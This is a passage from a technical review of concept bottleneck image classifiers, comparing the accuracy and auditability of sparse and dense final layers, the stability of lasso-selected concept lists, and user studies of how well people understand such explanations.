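Which kind of sparse head is more accurate depends on the dataset, though Oikarinen and colleagues call the two comparable. On CUB and ImageNet, the head on unnamed features is about two points more accurate than the head on concepts, and sparsity lowers its accuracy by less than two points. On the other three datasets, the head on concepts is 3 to 7 points more accurate, and the head on unnamed features is 6 to 12 points less accurate than the black box.

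The backbones' training data would explain this. The backbones used for CUB and ImageNet had already learned to separate the classes in the test, so a few features are probably enough to identify each class. The backbone used for Places365 had learned to recognise objects and animals. Its information about a scene such as an ice cream parlor is probably spread over hundreds of features, and a head limited to 30 of them misses most of it.

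Concept scores avoid this problem because each one is a weighted sum of all 2,048 backbone features. A single nonzero weight in the head therefore draws on the whole backbone, and thirty concepts can carry much more information than thirty features. The drawback for an auditor is that some of the complexity that sparsity removes from the head moves into the dense concept layer, where the weights are unreadable.

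### Five concepts per class

Thirty concepts are still a long list. Srivastava and colleagues measured accuracy at an NEC of 5. They compared Label-free CBM with their own VLG-CBM, whose concept layer learns from the output of an object detector that marks named things in the training photographs. They also tested LM4CV and LaBo, which work only with CLIP. LaBo is the model that Yang and colleagues built with 50 phrases per class. The averages in the table cover NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

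| Model | Backbone | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average | CUB, NEC 5 | CUB, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | trained on the test classes | 73.15 | 73.98 | 75.79 | 75.82 |
| Label-free CBM | trained on the test classes | 60.30 | 67.92 | 53.51 | 69.11 |
| VLG-CBM | CLIP | 59.74 | 62.70 | 60.38 | 66.03 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 52.88 | 62.24 | 31.35 | 52.70 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 24.27 | 45.53 | 41.97 | 59.27 |
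| LM4CV | CLIP | 3.77 | 26.65 | 3.63 | 15.25 |

Label-free CBM loses much of its accuracy when the list of concepts is shortened further. On ImageNet, accuracy falls from about 72% at 30 concepts per class to 60.30% at 5. On CUB, where sparsity had not reduced accuracy at 30 concepts, it falls from 74% to 53.51%. The decline seems to be slow at first and then steep, since accuracy across the five levels above the lowest averages 69.4% on ImageNet and 72.2% on CUB.

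When its backbone is trained on the test classes, VLG-CBM's accuracy at NEC 5 is almost as high as its average accuracy. De Santis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to leakage and leave the original version of VLG-CBM out of their comparison.

The choice of backbone matters about as much as the choice of method. Using CLIP instead of a backbone trained on the test classes lowers accuracy at NEC 5 by 7 to 22 points, depending on the model and test set. The comparison includes no black-box model with the CLIP backbone, so it doesn't show how much of this drop comes from weaker features and how much from needing longer lists of concepts.

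LM4CV's 3.77% follows from its dense head, which at this limit must separate a thousand classes using the same five scores. Because the scores are continuous, they can distinguish more than the 32 combinations that five present-or-absent concepts would allow. But a thousand classes in five dimensions lie close together, and a small error in one score can push an image into a neighbouring class.

The handicap is smaller with fewer classes. With five concepts, LM4CV reaches 14.64% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 53.72% on CIFAR-10. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a dense head is an inefficient way to keep explanations short. Their conclusion is fair for explanations of a class, but an auditor would have only five concept scores to test in LM4CV, compared with thousands in Label-free CBM.

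LaBo's figures need similar caution. The model had no built-in way to control NEC, so Srivastava and colleagues fitted their own sparse head to its concept scores.

### Five contributing concepts per decision

De Santis and colleagues (2026) used the other measure, NCC, at a coverage of 95%. Their model, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the backbone's features. They compared it with Label-free CBM, DN-CBM, and a version of VLG-CBM in which the detector checks every image for every concept. DN-CBM extracts general-purpose concepts from CLIP and names each one after the closest phrase. The accuracies below are for an NCC of 5.

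| Model | ImageNet | CUB | ISIC2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.15 | 76.67 | 79.37 |
| M-CBM | 72.18 | 73.70 | 72.75 |
| VLG-CBM, every image checked for every concept | not run | 69.12 | 64.55 |
| Label-free CBM | 62.20 | 58.08 | 61.44 |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP backbone | 60.23 | 48.12 | 43.92 |
| DN-CBM, smaller CLIP backbone | 46.71 | 38.21 | 35.38 |

(The modified VLG-CBM has no ImageNet result because the detector would have needed about 300 days of graphics-card time.)

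M-CBM's accuracy stays within 4.0 points of the black box's on ImageNet and 3.0 on CUB, but is 6.6 points lower on ISIC2018, a skin lesion dataset. Most ISIC2018 images show common moles, which can distort plain accuracy. When every lesion type counts equally, the loss is still 5.2 points, from 75.37% to 70.14%.

These gaps again combine the accuracy lost by using concepts with the accuracy lost to sparsity. Loosening the NCC limit gives a rough idea of how much is due to sparsity. Averaged over NCC levels from 5 to 30, M-CBM reaches 73.64% on ImageNet, recovering 1.5 of the 4.0 points lost; 74.18% on CUB, recovering 0.5 of 3.0; and 75.51% on ISIC2018, recovering 2.8 of 6.6. A dense final layer might recover more.

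M-CBM's 72.18% on ImageNet was measured at an NCC of 5, which is an easier limit to meet than the NEC of 5 used for VLG-CBM's 73.15%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable even though both papers refer to five concepts. De Santis and colleagues also measured M-CBM at an NEC of 5, which shows the difference between the two limits.

| M-CBM | ImageNet | CUB | ISIC2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at NCC 5 | 72.18 | 73.70 | 72.75 |
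| Accuracy at NEC 5 | 71.23 | 72.54 | 69.38 |
| Concepts in use at NCC 5 | 2,572 | 271 | 47 |
| Concepts in use at NEC 5 | 2,343 | 253 | 29 |

VLG-CBM's 73.15% should therefore be compared with 71.23%. The choice of measure changes accuracy by about one point on ImageNet and CUB, but by 3.4 points on ISIC2018. Because ISIC2018 has only seven classes, an NEC of 5 leaves the model with 29 concepts instead of 47, which supports De Santis and colleagues' objection to NEC.

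### When a sparse head does as well as a dense one

As on CUB, sparsity did not reduce accuracy in class-incremental learning, where a model receives its classes in batches and may not keep images from earlier batches. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and sparse heads in this setting. Its model adds new concepts with each batch, then retrains the head on all the classes seen so far.

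The model keeps only the average feature vector of each old class. To replace the missing images, it takes the features of images from the most similar new class, shifts them so that their average matches that of the old class, and passes them through the concept layer. The head then trains on real concept scores for the new classes and on these artificial scores, called pseudo-concepts, for the old classes.

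The sparse heads have 35 to 55 nonzero weights per class. Each accuracy below is an average over all stages of learning, with the model tested at each stage on the classes seen so far, so the figures are not comparable with those for ordinary training. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small images in 200 classes.

| Number of batches | CIFAR-100, dense | CIFAR-100, sparse | TinyImageNet, dense | TinyImageNet, sparse |
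|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| 10 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 47.0 | 48.5 |

On TinyImageNet the sparse head is 1.5 to 2.1 points more accurate than the dense head. On CIFAR-100 they differ by half a point or less and neither is consistently better, so calling it a tie seems fairer than Javadi and colleagues' summary that dense heads do slightly worse on both datasets. They suggest that a dense head adapts too closely to the pseudo-concepts, which differ from the real scores used in testing, while a sparse head relies on fewer pseudo-concepts and is more robust.

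If they are right, this is another form of the CUB effect. The penalty helps when the training data are scarce or unrepresentative, because many small weights would then fit patterns that don't recur. The same gain is unlikely on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million real training images and where Oikarinen and colleagues found a loss of two points of accuracy at a similar number of weights per class. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet runs also used a small backbone, a ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet for CIFAR-100 and on Places365 for TinyImageNet.

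Javadi and colleagues also removed concepts from the vocabulary at random before training. With half of the concepts, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 48.6% to 47.5% on TinyImageNet. With a quarter, it fell to 65.5% and 46.5%. The full vocabularies have 872 and 1,700 concepts, so the smallest ones still had a few hundred.

The losses are small because large vocabularies contain many substitutes. When the bird model lost "blue head" and "small, forked tail" as concepts for the tree swallow, it put weight on "blue eyes" and "small, rounded body" instead. Such a swap harms the explanation more than the accuracy, since a tree swallow's eyes are not blue. Deliberate selection can shrink the vocabulary much further than random removal without losing much accuracy, at least for tasks with few classes, as *AnyBottle* shows with its few dozen concepts.

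### Why the cost varies

A short list of concepts generally lowers accuracy more when there are more classes. The clearest evidence comes from label-free CBM with a CLIP backbone, which Srivastava and colleagues ran on several test sets. Its accuracy at NEC 5 is below its average over the six NEC levels by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 5.7 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 9.4 on ImageNet (1,000 classes). With each added class, the model has more similar classes to tell apart, and the same concepts may not be enough. Colour may separate a lemon from an orange, for example, but the model needs a different concept to separate a lemon from a yellow tennis ball.

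Similarity between classes matters too. The same gap is 21 points on CUB, which has only 200 classes. All the classes are birds, and concepts shared by many species take up places on the list without distinguishing those species from each other.

Variety within a class also increases the accuracy lost to sparsity, though the evidence is less direct. The ISIC2018 results of De Santis and colleagues fit their argument about the pineapple photographs, since accuracy rises when the model can use different concepts for different images of the same lesion type. At 30 concepts per class, sparsity reduced accuracy most on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and two photographs of the same kind of scene may have few objects in common. But the backbone used for Places365 had also been trained on another task, which could explain the loss instead, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

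How well the vocabulary fits the task can matter more than all of this. Oikarinen and colleagues rebuilt their models with concepts from ConceptNet instead of GPT-3. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.5 points on four of the test sets, but on CUB it fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet is a database of everyday facts and has no useful concepts for a class like "groove-billed ani". A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily help. When they stopped removing near-duplicates from the ImageNet vocabulary, it grew to 6,515 concepts and accuracy fell to 70.90%, even though the solver left the final layer less sparse than the others. They suspect that the solver finds worse solutions when there are too many concepts.

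In the most telling test of vocabulary, De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an openly available model, for naming the concepts and labelling the images. They kept the same backbone and method for fitting the head. InternVL3.5 produced vaguer names that often duplicated one another, and after merging, the ImageNet vocabulary had 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648. The labels were also less reliable, so the names may not be the only cause of the results that followed.

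| ImageNet accuracy of M-CBM | NCC 5 | Average over NCC 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and labels from GPT-4.1 | 72.18 | 73.64 |
| Concepts and labels from InternVL3.5 | 56.76 | 68.76 |

The weaker vocabulary lowers average accuracy by about 5 points, but at an NCC of 5 it lowers accuracy by 15. With a longer list, the head can combine many poor concepts to make up for a missing good one, which keeps accuracy up and hides the weakness. A developer whose model loses a dozen points when the limit drops to five therefore has reason to inspect the concepts before deciding that the task needs longer lists.

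## Can a dense final layer over thousands of concepts be checked at all?

The final layer of Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model has 4,505 weights for each of 1,000 classes, about 4.5 million in total. In the sparse version, only 34,550 of them are nonzero, about 35 per class. At one second per weight, an auditor would need 75 minutes to read the dense weights for a single class and 156 eight-hour days to read them all. The sparse weights would take about 35 seconds per class and less than ten hours in total.

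People can read a weight without being able to judge whether it is reasonable, and they may struggle with lists far shorter than the thousands of weights in a dense final layer. In practice, nobody reads the whole layer. Explanations show the few largest terms and combine the rest, which works only if those few determine the prediction.

### How much the largest contributions cover

Oikarinen and colleagues trained their ImageNet model without the sparsity penalty and charted how much each concept contributed to one decision. Given a photograph of a toy poodle, the model predicted "miniature poodle" with 96.3% confidence and a class score of 25.29. The largest individual contributions came from "long, curly hair" and "a poodle", but also from "a ram", "pepper", "a marshmallow" and "a person in a lab coat". Two of them were −0.47 and −0.36. Even with the same sign, five contributions of about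 0.4 would add up to only 2.0, or 8% of the score. The last bar in the chart combined 4,512 other concepts and made up nearly the whole score.

Thousands of small weights can together affect the output more than a few large ones. For example, if 4,500 standardised concept scores vary independently and each has a weight of magnitude 0.01, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4,500 = 0.67 across images. That is about as much as one of the largest weights in the sparse head would produce. If every pair of scores instead has a correlation of 0.1 and the weights all have the same sign, the standard deviation rises to 14.

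Javadi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their model for class-incremental learning. They compared two explanations of one sturgeon photograph, one from a sparse head and one from a head trained without the sparsity penalty. Both heads classified the photograph correctly. A few concepts dominated the sparse head's explanation. In the dense head's explanation, each of the top concepts contributed little, and the combined bar was the largest.

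LaBo's final layer is dense by design, so each of its thousands of phrases has a weight for every bird species. Srivastava and colleagues printed LaBo's five largest contributions for three bird photographs. For one photograph, the five are "one of the most beautiful north american songbirds" and four similar phrases, each contributing 0.02. The remaining phrases together contribute 41.25, so the list explains almost none of the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues write that LaBo's top five usually account for less than 0.01% of a prediction, but their printed numbers give about 0.2%.

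The same three photographs allow a comparison with sparse heads. The percentages below, calculated from the printed contributions, are the share of the class score, excluding the bias, that comes from the five concepts shown.

| Model | Weights per class | Bird 1 | Bird 2 | Bird 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | all phrases | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| LaBo with a new sparse head | 5 on average | 100% | 99.7% | 89% |
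| Label-free CBM | about 30 | 63% | 58% | 50% |
| Label-free CBM with a sparser head | 5 on average | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VLG-CBM | 5 on average | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With about 30 weights per class, the top five concepts account for half to two thirds of a decision, far more than in a dense final layer but not enough to ignore the rest. With an average of five weights per class, they account for nearly all of it. LaBo's figure is 89% rather than 100% because the class in question has more than five weights.

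There are only three photographs, and the developers of VLG-CBM chose them to illustrate its advantages. The percentages may also be too generous, because the bar for the other concepts is a net sum in which positive and negative contributions cancel. Cancellation is extreme in LM4CV, which has a dense head over a smaller vocabulary. On the third photograph, two of its concepts contribute 141 and 100, while the concepts outside the top five contribute −257 in total, so a percentage would be meaningless.

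Full coverage also doesn't make an explanation good. When Srivastava and colleagues limited LM4CV to five concepts, its list became complete for every image, but the model had to explain all three birds with the same five phrases. One phrase compares the bird's tail with the tails of other pelican species.

### Deleting all but five weights per class

Coverage measures how large the omitted part is, but not whether it affects the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB. For each class, they kept the five weights with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero without retraining, and counted how many predictions changed.

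| Model | Head before deletion | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | sparse, 5 weights per class | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | sparse, about 30 weights per class | 49.21% |
| LaBo | dense | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | dense | 98.34% |

With only its five largest weights kept, LM4CV made the same prediction as the original model in 1.66% of cases. Random guessing among 200 species would match in 0.5%, so those five weights preserve almost nothing of what the model does. This is consistent with LM4CV's large contributions cancelling each other out, because removing one side of a cancellation leaves a total unrelated to the original.

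The result for Label-free CBM is the most informative because its head was already sparse. Deleting about 25 of 30 weights per class changed half of the predictions, so an auditor can't read just a few of the 30 concepts in place of the full list. Retraining the head with five weights per class produces a short, complete list, but it lowers this model's accuracy on CUB by about 20 points.

VLG-CBM's 0.12% is close to guaranteed, because most of its classes have around five nonzero weights and the deletion affects only the few that have more. If the test used the 5,790 photographs on which Srivastava and colleagues analysed explanations, seven predictions changed. The result is useful confirmation that an auditor can rely on a five-concept row when the head uses only five concepts for that class.

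Srivastava and colleagues conclude that charts of the top five contributions do not faithfully explain the other models' decisions. However, their test selects concepts by weight, while such charts select them by contribution, so it does not quite test the charts. In the lemon example, "lime" has only the fourth-largest weight, but in a photograph full of limes it could contribute more than any other concept. The deletion test better fits the auditor's first task, listing what a class depends on by reading its row of weights. The test is also harsh, because the biases and remaining weights were fitted with all the terms present. Some of the changed predictions may reflect this mismatch rather than the importance of any deleted concept.

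### Why a single dense weight has no settled meaning

Even an auditor with unlimited time who read all 4,505 weights for "lemon" would face a further problem, which follows from the algebra of the two linear layers. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental result.

Let $w$ be the row of head weights for one class, written as a column. The class score is $w^\top W_c z + b$. Now add to $w$ any vector $v$ for which $v^\top W_c = 0$. Then

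$$(w+v)^\top W_c z + b \;=\; w^\top W_c z + b$$

for every possible image. The two sets of weights differ, but no test on images can tell them apart.

Such vectors always exist when there are more concepts than backbone features. $W_c$ has $k$ rows, but its rank cannot exceed $d$, the number of features, so the vectors $v$ form a space of at least $k-d$ dimensions. For each class, this is at least 4,505 − 2,048 = 2,457 dimensions in the ImageNet model and 2,202 − 2,048 = 154 in the Places365 model. Standardising the concept scores changes which vectors have this property but not the dimension of the space they form.

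An invented example shows how this affects an explanation. A backbone has two features, and the concept layer computes three concepts from them: "yellow colour", "oval shape" and "yellow oval object". The third concept's score is always the sum of the first two. On one photograph of a lemon, the scores are 2, 1 and 3. The four heads below all give this photograph a lemon score of 1.5, and their lemon scores match on every other image too.

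| Head | Weight of yellow colour | Weight of oval shape | Weight of yellow oval object | Contribution of yellow colour | Lemon score after setting yellow colour to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

Heads A, B and D define the same classifier, but an auditor who reads head A would report that yellow counts in favour of "lemon", one who reads head B would report that yellow is irrelevant, and one who reads head D would report that it counts against "lemon".

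The last column shows an intervention on the yellow score alone. No real image could have those scores, because changing yellow would also change "yellow oval object". The heads agree on all real images but respond differently to the intervention. So the result of an intervention on a dense head depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights the developer obtained.

Training settles on one set of weights. Without a penalty, gradient steps never move the weights along the directions $v$, since doing so doesn't change the loss. The finished head therefore keeps the random values it started with in those directions. A penalty on the squares removes this dependence on the starting weights by selecting the set with the smallest sum of squares, which in the example is 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A penalty on absolute values selects head B. Either penalty makes the weights reproducible, but the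 penalty, not the images, determines which of the equivalent heads is selected.

Short rows mostly avoid this exact ambiguity. In the ImageNet model, a vector $v$ would normally need nonzero entries for more than 2,048 concepts, unless some concepts are duplicates or simple combinations of a few others. Two different rows with 35 weights each differ in at most 70 places, so they cannot normally give identical scores on all images. The model's behaviour therefore normally determines the weights an auditor reads in such a row.

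Srivastava and colleagues also use the surplus of concepts over features to prove that even a random concept layer can reproduce any linear classifier on the backbone's features.

### What speaks for dense heads

A dense head may still be auditable if its vocabulary is small. For the skin-lesion task it would have only 511 weights, which an auditor could read in under ten minutes at one second each. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which selects concepts from the backbone's features, suggests that small vocabularies can be enough for somewhat larger tasks. The method's accuracy, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, nearly stops rising at 300 concepts and is still reasonable at 50. The paper also reports that the number of concepts needed does not depend on the number of classes, though none of these datasets has more than 200 classes.

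A model with 50 or 300 concepts also has fewer concepts than a typical backbone has features, so the ambiguity just described largely disappears. One harmless ambiguity remains, because adding the same amount to a concept's weight in every class shifts all class scores equally and changes no prediction. An auditor should therefore compare a concept's weights across classes instead of reading each one in isolation.

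The evaluation in *AnyBottle* could help an auditor decide how much of a small vocabulary to read. Because the model adds concepts in a fixed order, its developers can measure how many it needs to reach 90%, 95% or 98% of its accuracy with all of them. An auditor with little time could start with those concepts. The rest may still matter for rare cases, which have little effect on accuracy averaged over images.

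For large vocabularies, auditors can use software to sort 4.5 million weights in a moment, find every class in which "a person in a lab coat" has a large weight, or add up the contributions of all colour concepts. Such searches are useful when the auditor already suspects something. But because the weights are ambiguous, the results can differ between equivalent heads. In the example, a search for classes that depend on yellow would find "lemon" in heads A, C and D but miss it in head B. Adding up groups of concepts helps only if the equivalent heads shift weight within groups and not between them.

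The best argument for dense heads is that many checks don't need readable weights. An auditor who worries about supermarket labels can collect photographs of lemons with and without labels and compare the model's accuracy on the two sets. The result is valid for any head, and it would be the same for all four heads in the table. Although their head is sparse, Oikarinen and colleagues rely on validation images to judge their manual edits.

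Such tests can check a dense head thoroughly, but they work just as well on an ordinary black-box classifier, so they give no reason to add a concept layer. They also cover only the problems that someone thought to test. Reading a row of weights can reveal a dependence nobody suspected, but the rows of a dense head over thousands of concepts are too long to read.

### How arbitrary is a sparse list?

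A sparse row has a similar problem. The images, the concept scores and the penalty determine its weights, but a small change in any of these can produce a different list of concepts with almost the same accuracy.

The cause is correlation between concepts. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that when several features are noisy copies of the same signal, the lasso (linear regression with a penalty only on the absolute values of the weights) tends to select one, in effect at random, and then select unrelated features. The usual elastic net adds a small penalty on their squares, which does little to prevent this.

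Chance is more likely to decide which concept enters a row first when there are fewer images per class. In an invented example, lemons have a true average score of 2.00 on "yellow colour" and 1.98 on "yellow skin", and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across lemons. With 30 training photographs per class, as on CUB, "yellow skin" would have the higher average in about 36% of samples and would wrongly enter the row first. With 1,300 photographs, as on ImageNet, this would happen in less than 1% of samples. This suggests that lists for small datasets are less reliable.

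The lasso can select different variables from run to run even when the variables are uncorrelated. *S-LIME* (2021) ran it on three independent variables with no noise, where the true effects were 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 data points, the third variable entered before the second in about 20% of runs, so a developer who stopped at two variables would have reported a different pair in those runs.

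For CBMs, the most direct evidence comes from Oikarinen and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 for the ImageNet concepts a second time and rebuilt the model. The new vocabulary had 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% before, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The explanations changed much more. On two randomly chosen images, the two models used noticeably different concepts and weights. For one image, both models relied on "wipes" and "toiletries", but the contributions of these concepts differed.

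They present this as a sign of consistency, since accuracy hardly changed and the new concepts were still relevant. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because two equally accurate models can give different reasons for the same decision, and their accuracy is no basis for choosing between those reasons. However, the experiment changed the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The comparison of explanations also uses only two images.

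A developer could run the missing experiment simply by keeping the concept layer fixed, refitting the sparse head on resampled training images, and counting how many concepts remain in each row. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated their training three times but report the variation only for accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues used one fixed random seed and report no error bars, because repeating their experiments would have taken too many resources. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that work on CBMs generally studies a single model, although many models can fit the same data almost equally well. It aims to build a collection of such models, and argues that varying the linear layer alone covers a small part of the possible models.

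Researchers in other fields have done the resampling. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) uses the lasso to choose genes for a survival model. The original analysis selected four genes, and refitting on resampled data brought in several others. One of the new genes had a correlation of 0.978 with one of the original four and had probably replaced it. Only one of the original four had a range of plausible weights that excluded zero.

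A short list of concepts may be less stable than a long one. *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021) refitted models on many simulated datasets and measured how often they selected the same predictors. Correlation between predictors made selection less stable for the lasso and, to some extent, for the elastic net. Two fits were also less likely to agree when selection was strong, because each kept fewer predictors. If this carries over to concepts, a final layer with five weights per class is harder to reproduce than one with 30, though easier to read.

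A model of hospital records provides evidence on the other side. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) learns a set of unnamed concepts, then trains a separate component to select the important ones for each patient. With the concepts held fixed, retraining this component from five random seeds produced similar importance rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This suggests that much of the instability arises when the concepts change. But the test varied the seed and not the data, and an elastic-net head barely depends on the seed anyway.

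Removing duplicates from the vocabulary reduces the problem. In a CIFAR-10 model that Oikarinen and colleagues trained without any filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". Javadi and colleagues found that filtering out repeated concepts nearly halved the vocabulary by the end of incremental training, and they expect this to make explanations more stable. But the filters compare the wording of concepts, while the penalty responds to their scores. "Four wheels" and "a steering wheel" are different phrases, but if their scores rise and fall together across the training images, either can replace the other in the final layer.

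Even when the selection of concepts is unstable, a row accurately lists the inputs that a finished model's head uses for a class. If "supermarket label" has zero weight for "lemon", this head does not use that concept score for "lemon", though another fit might have. But the row is a poor guide to what distinguishes lemons in general, or to what the next version of the model will use, so an auditor has to read the rows again after each retraining. A developer can also search many equally accurate heads for one with a respectable list of concepts, perhaps replacing "supermarket label" with "printed text" while the classifier still uses the same cue.

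*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes the general difficulty, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. If many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret. Averaging them may not help, because many averages may be equally good. An alternative is to examine a set of good sparse models and report what they have in common.

For concept lists, this would mean refitting the head on many subsamples and keeping the concepts that appear most often, a procedure called stability selection. It can fail through what *Cluster Stability Selection* calls vote splitting. If half of the fits use "yellow colour" and the other half use "yellow skin", both can rank below a weaker concept that has no near-duplicate and appears in 70%. The auditor would then drop yellow from the list, although every fit used it. The auditor can avoid this error by grouping concepts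 whose scores are highly correlated and counting how often any member of each group appears.

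## Do people understand a sparse final layer better?

A short row of weights is quicker to read than a long one, but a reader may still not know how the model will behave. Several research teams have studied this with paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some asked the workers to predict what a model would do. Others asked which of two explanations seemed more reasonable. These preferences are less useful to an auditor than the predictions, because people may find an explanation reasonable even if it leaves out most of what determined the decision.

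### Predicting the model's output

The clearest evidence for sparsity comes from Wong and colleagues, who compared a dense and a sparse head on the same ImageNet backbone. The dense head used all 2,048 features for every class, and the sparse head used about 39. Because the features had no names, the workers saw each one as a synthetic picture generated to activate it as strongly as possible. Pictures generated from an ordinary network are often hard to make out, so the team chose a backbone trained to resist deliberately altered images. This training tends to give clearer pictures but lowers accuracy. The model with the sparse head classified 57.65% of test images correctly.

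In each task, the workers saw pictures of five features that the head used for one class, each with an importance score from 0 to 100, but were not told the class. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the pictures. One photograph ranked near the very top of all test images by the probability the model gave the hidden class, and the other two ranked lower. The correct answer was the photograph with the highest probability, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The team ran 1,000 tasks for each head, covering 100 classes. Five workers did each task, and the team combined their answers in a vote weighted by how confident each worker felt.

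| Correct answers (%) | Dense head | Sparse head |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.61 | 63.02 |
| Correct photograph shows the hidden class | 44.02 | 72.22 |
| Correct photograph shows another class | 30.64 | 57.33 |

With the dense head, the workers did barely better than guessing. The last row is the most relevant to an audit, because recognising the hidden class was not enough to find the right photograph in those tasks. The workers had to notice that something else in a photograph resembled the features the model uses, and with the sparse head they usually did.

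The comparison favours the sparse head because the workers saw only five features, drawn at random from those with at least 5% of the largest weight for the class. Five is a sizeable share of the sparse head's 39 features, but probably a small share of those that matter in the dense head. In a separate test on the same kind of backbone, Wong and colleagues let each head use only its ten largest weights per class. The dense head's accuracy fell from 61.23% to 28.99%, and the sparse head's from 59.99% to 45.82%. So the workers may have failed with the dense head because five features reveal little about it, even to someone who understands those features perfectly. The result is still useful, because an auditor with limited time has the same problem, but it doesn't show how well people would predict the dense model if they could study the whole row of weights.

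It is also unclear how far the result applies to CBMs. A concept name is easier to read than a synthetic picture, but the picture comes from the feature itself, while a name may not match what the concept score measures.

### How many concepts people can handle

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the number of named concepts. They fitted a separate linear model to predict the output of an ordinary scene classifier from human labels of the objects in each image. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights kept the number of concepts low. This linear model has the same form as a sparse head, but it only approximates the classifier, whereas the head of a CBM is part of the model.

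Each of the 125 workers received one kind of explanation for four scene classes, either a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example photographs that the model had assigned to each class. Workers with a list marked every concept as present or absent in a new photograph. The interface used their answers to calculate a score for each class, and they then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

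| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Median time per photograph (seconds) | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |
| Share of present concepts that workers recognised (%) | 71.7 | 61.0 | 56.8 | – |
| Correct predictions (%) | 64.8 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 60.0 |

Workers with longer lists spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with 8. They also missed more of the concepts that were present. The standard deviations for recognition were 25 to 28 percentage points. If these measure variation between workers, the drop in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is a little over two standard errors, and the drop from 8 to 16 could be due to chance.

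Predictions, however, were no better with 8 concepts than with 32. In the last row, a worker's prediction for each of the three lists is the class that scores highest given the concepts the worker marked. Overlooking one concept may matter less when many others on the list point to the same class. Predictions from all three lists were much more accurate than guessing among four classes (25%), but only slightly more accurate than those from the example photographs, which took less time and involved no concepts.

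The workers then chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. They saw charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agreed with the model, so they knew how much agreement they would lose with a shorter list. Sixteen was the most popular choice, with 33%, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% wanted 64 concepts, which leaves about 12% for 4.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. The preferences and the falling recognition rate support keeping lists short, but the experiment did not find a length at which people could no longer use them. In the prediction task, people did as well with the longest list, which had 32 concepts, as with the shortest. The workers had little experience with machine learning. The team expects that this did not affect how well they recognised concepts, but that developers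 debugging a model may accept a longer explanation if it is more accurate.

Their limit is not directly comparable with NEC either, because all four classes shared one list. In a head with 30 concepts per class, an auditor comparing the rows for "lemon" and "orange" may have to read up to 60 different concepts.

To check whether a CBM's concept scores are right, an auditor must look at the photograph and decide which concepts it shows, as these workers did. Even with only 8 concepts to consider, the workers missed more than a quarter of those the original annotators had marked as present.

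### Which explanation seems more reasonable

Oikarinen and colleagues tested sparsity directly in a CBM and found almost no effect. The study is in an appendix they added after the conference version of their paper. They compared their sparse ImageNet CBM with three other models: the same CBM with a dense final layer, an ordinary network with its usual dense final layer, and an ordinary network with a sparse one. For the ordinary networks, they used software to label each unnamed feature with the phrase that best matched its activations.

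Workers saw a photograph and two lists, each naming the five concepts that contributed most to one model's prediction. They said which list was the more reasonable explanation, and why. Each of the three comparisons used 350 photographs with three raters per photograph, making 3,150 judgements in total.

The raters preferred the sparse CBM's explanations to those of the ordinary dense network in 64.2% of judgements, and to those of the ordinary sparse network in 65.2%. Some raters contradicted themselves, for instance by calling two lists equally reasonable and then giving a reason for preferring one. Without these raters, the figures rise to 74.4% and 78.8%. But the raters had little preference between lists from the sparse and dense versions of the same CBM.

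The results for the ordinary networks also suggest, indirectly, that sparsity did not make explanations more reasonable. If it had, the CBM should have won less often against the sparse network than against the dense one, but it won slightly more often. With about 1,050 judgements in each comparison, the one-point difference before filtering is well within chance.

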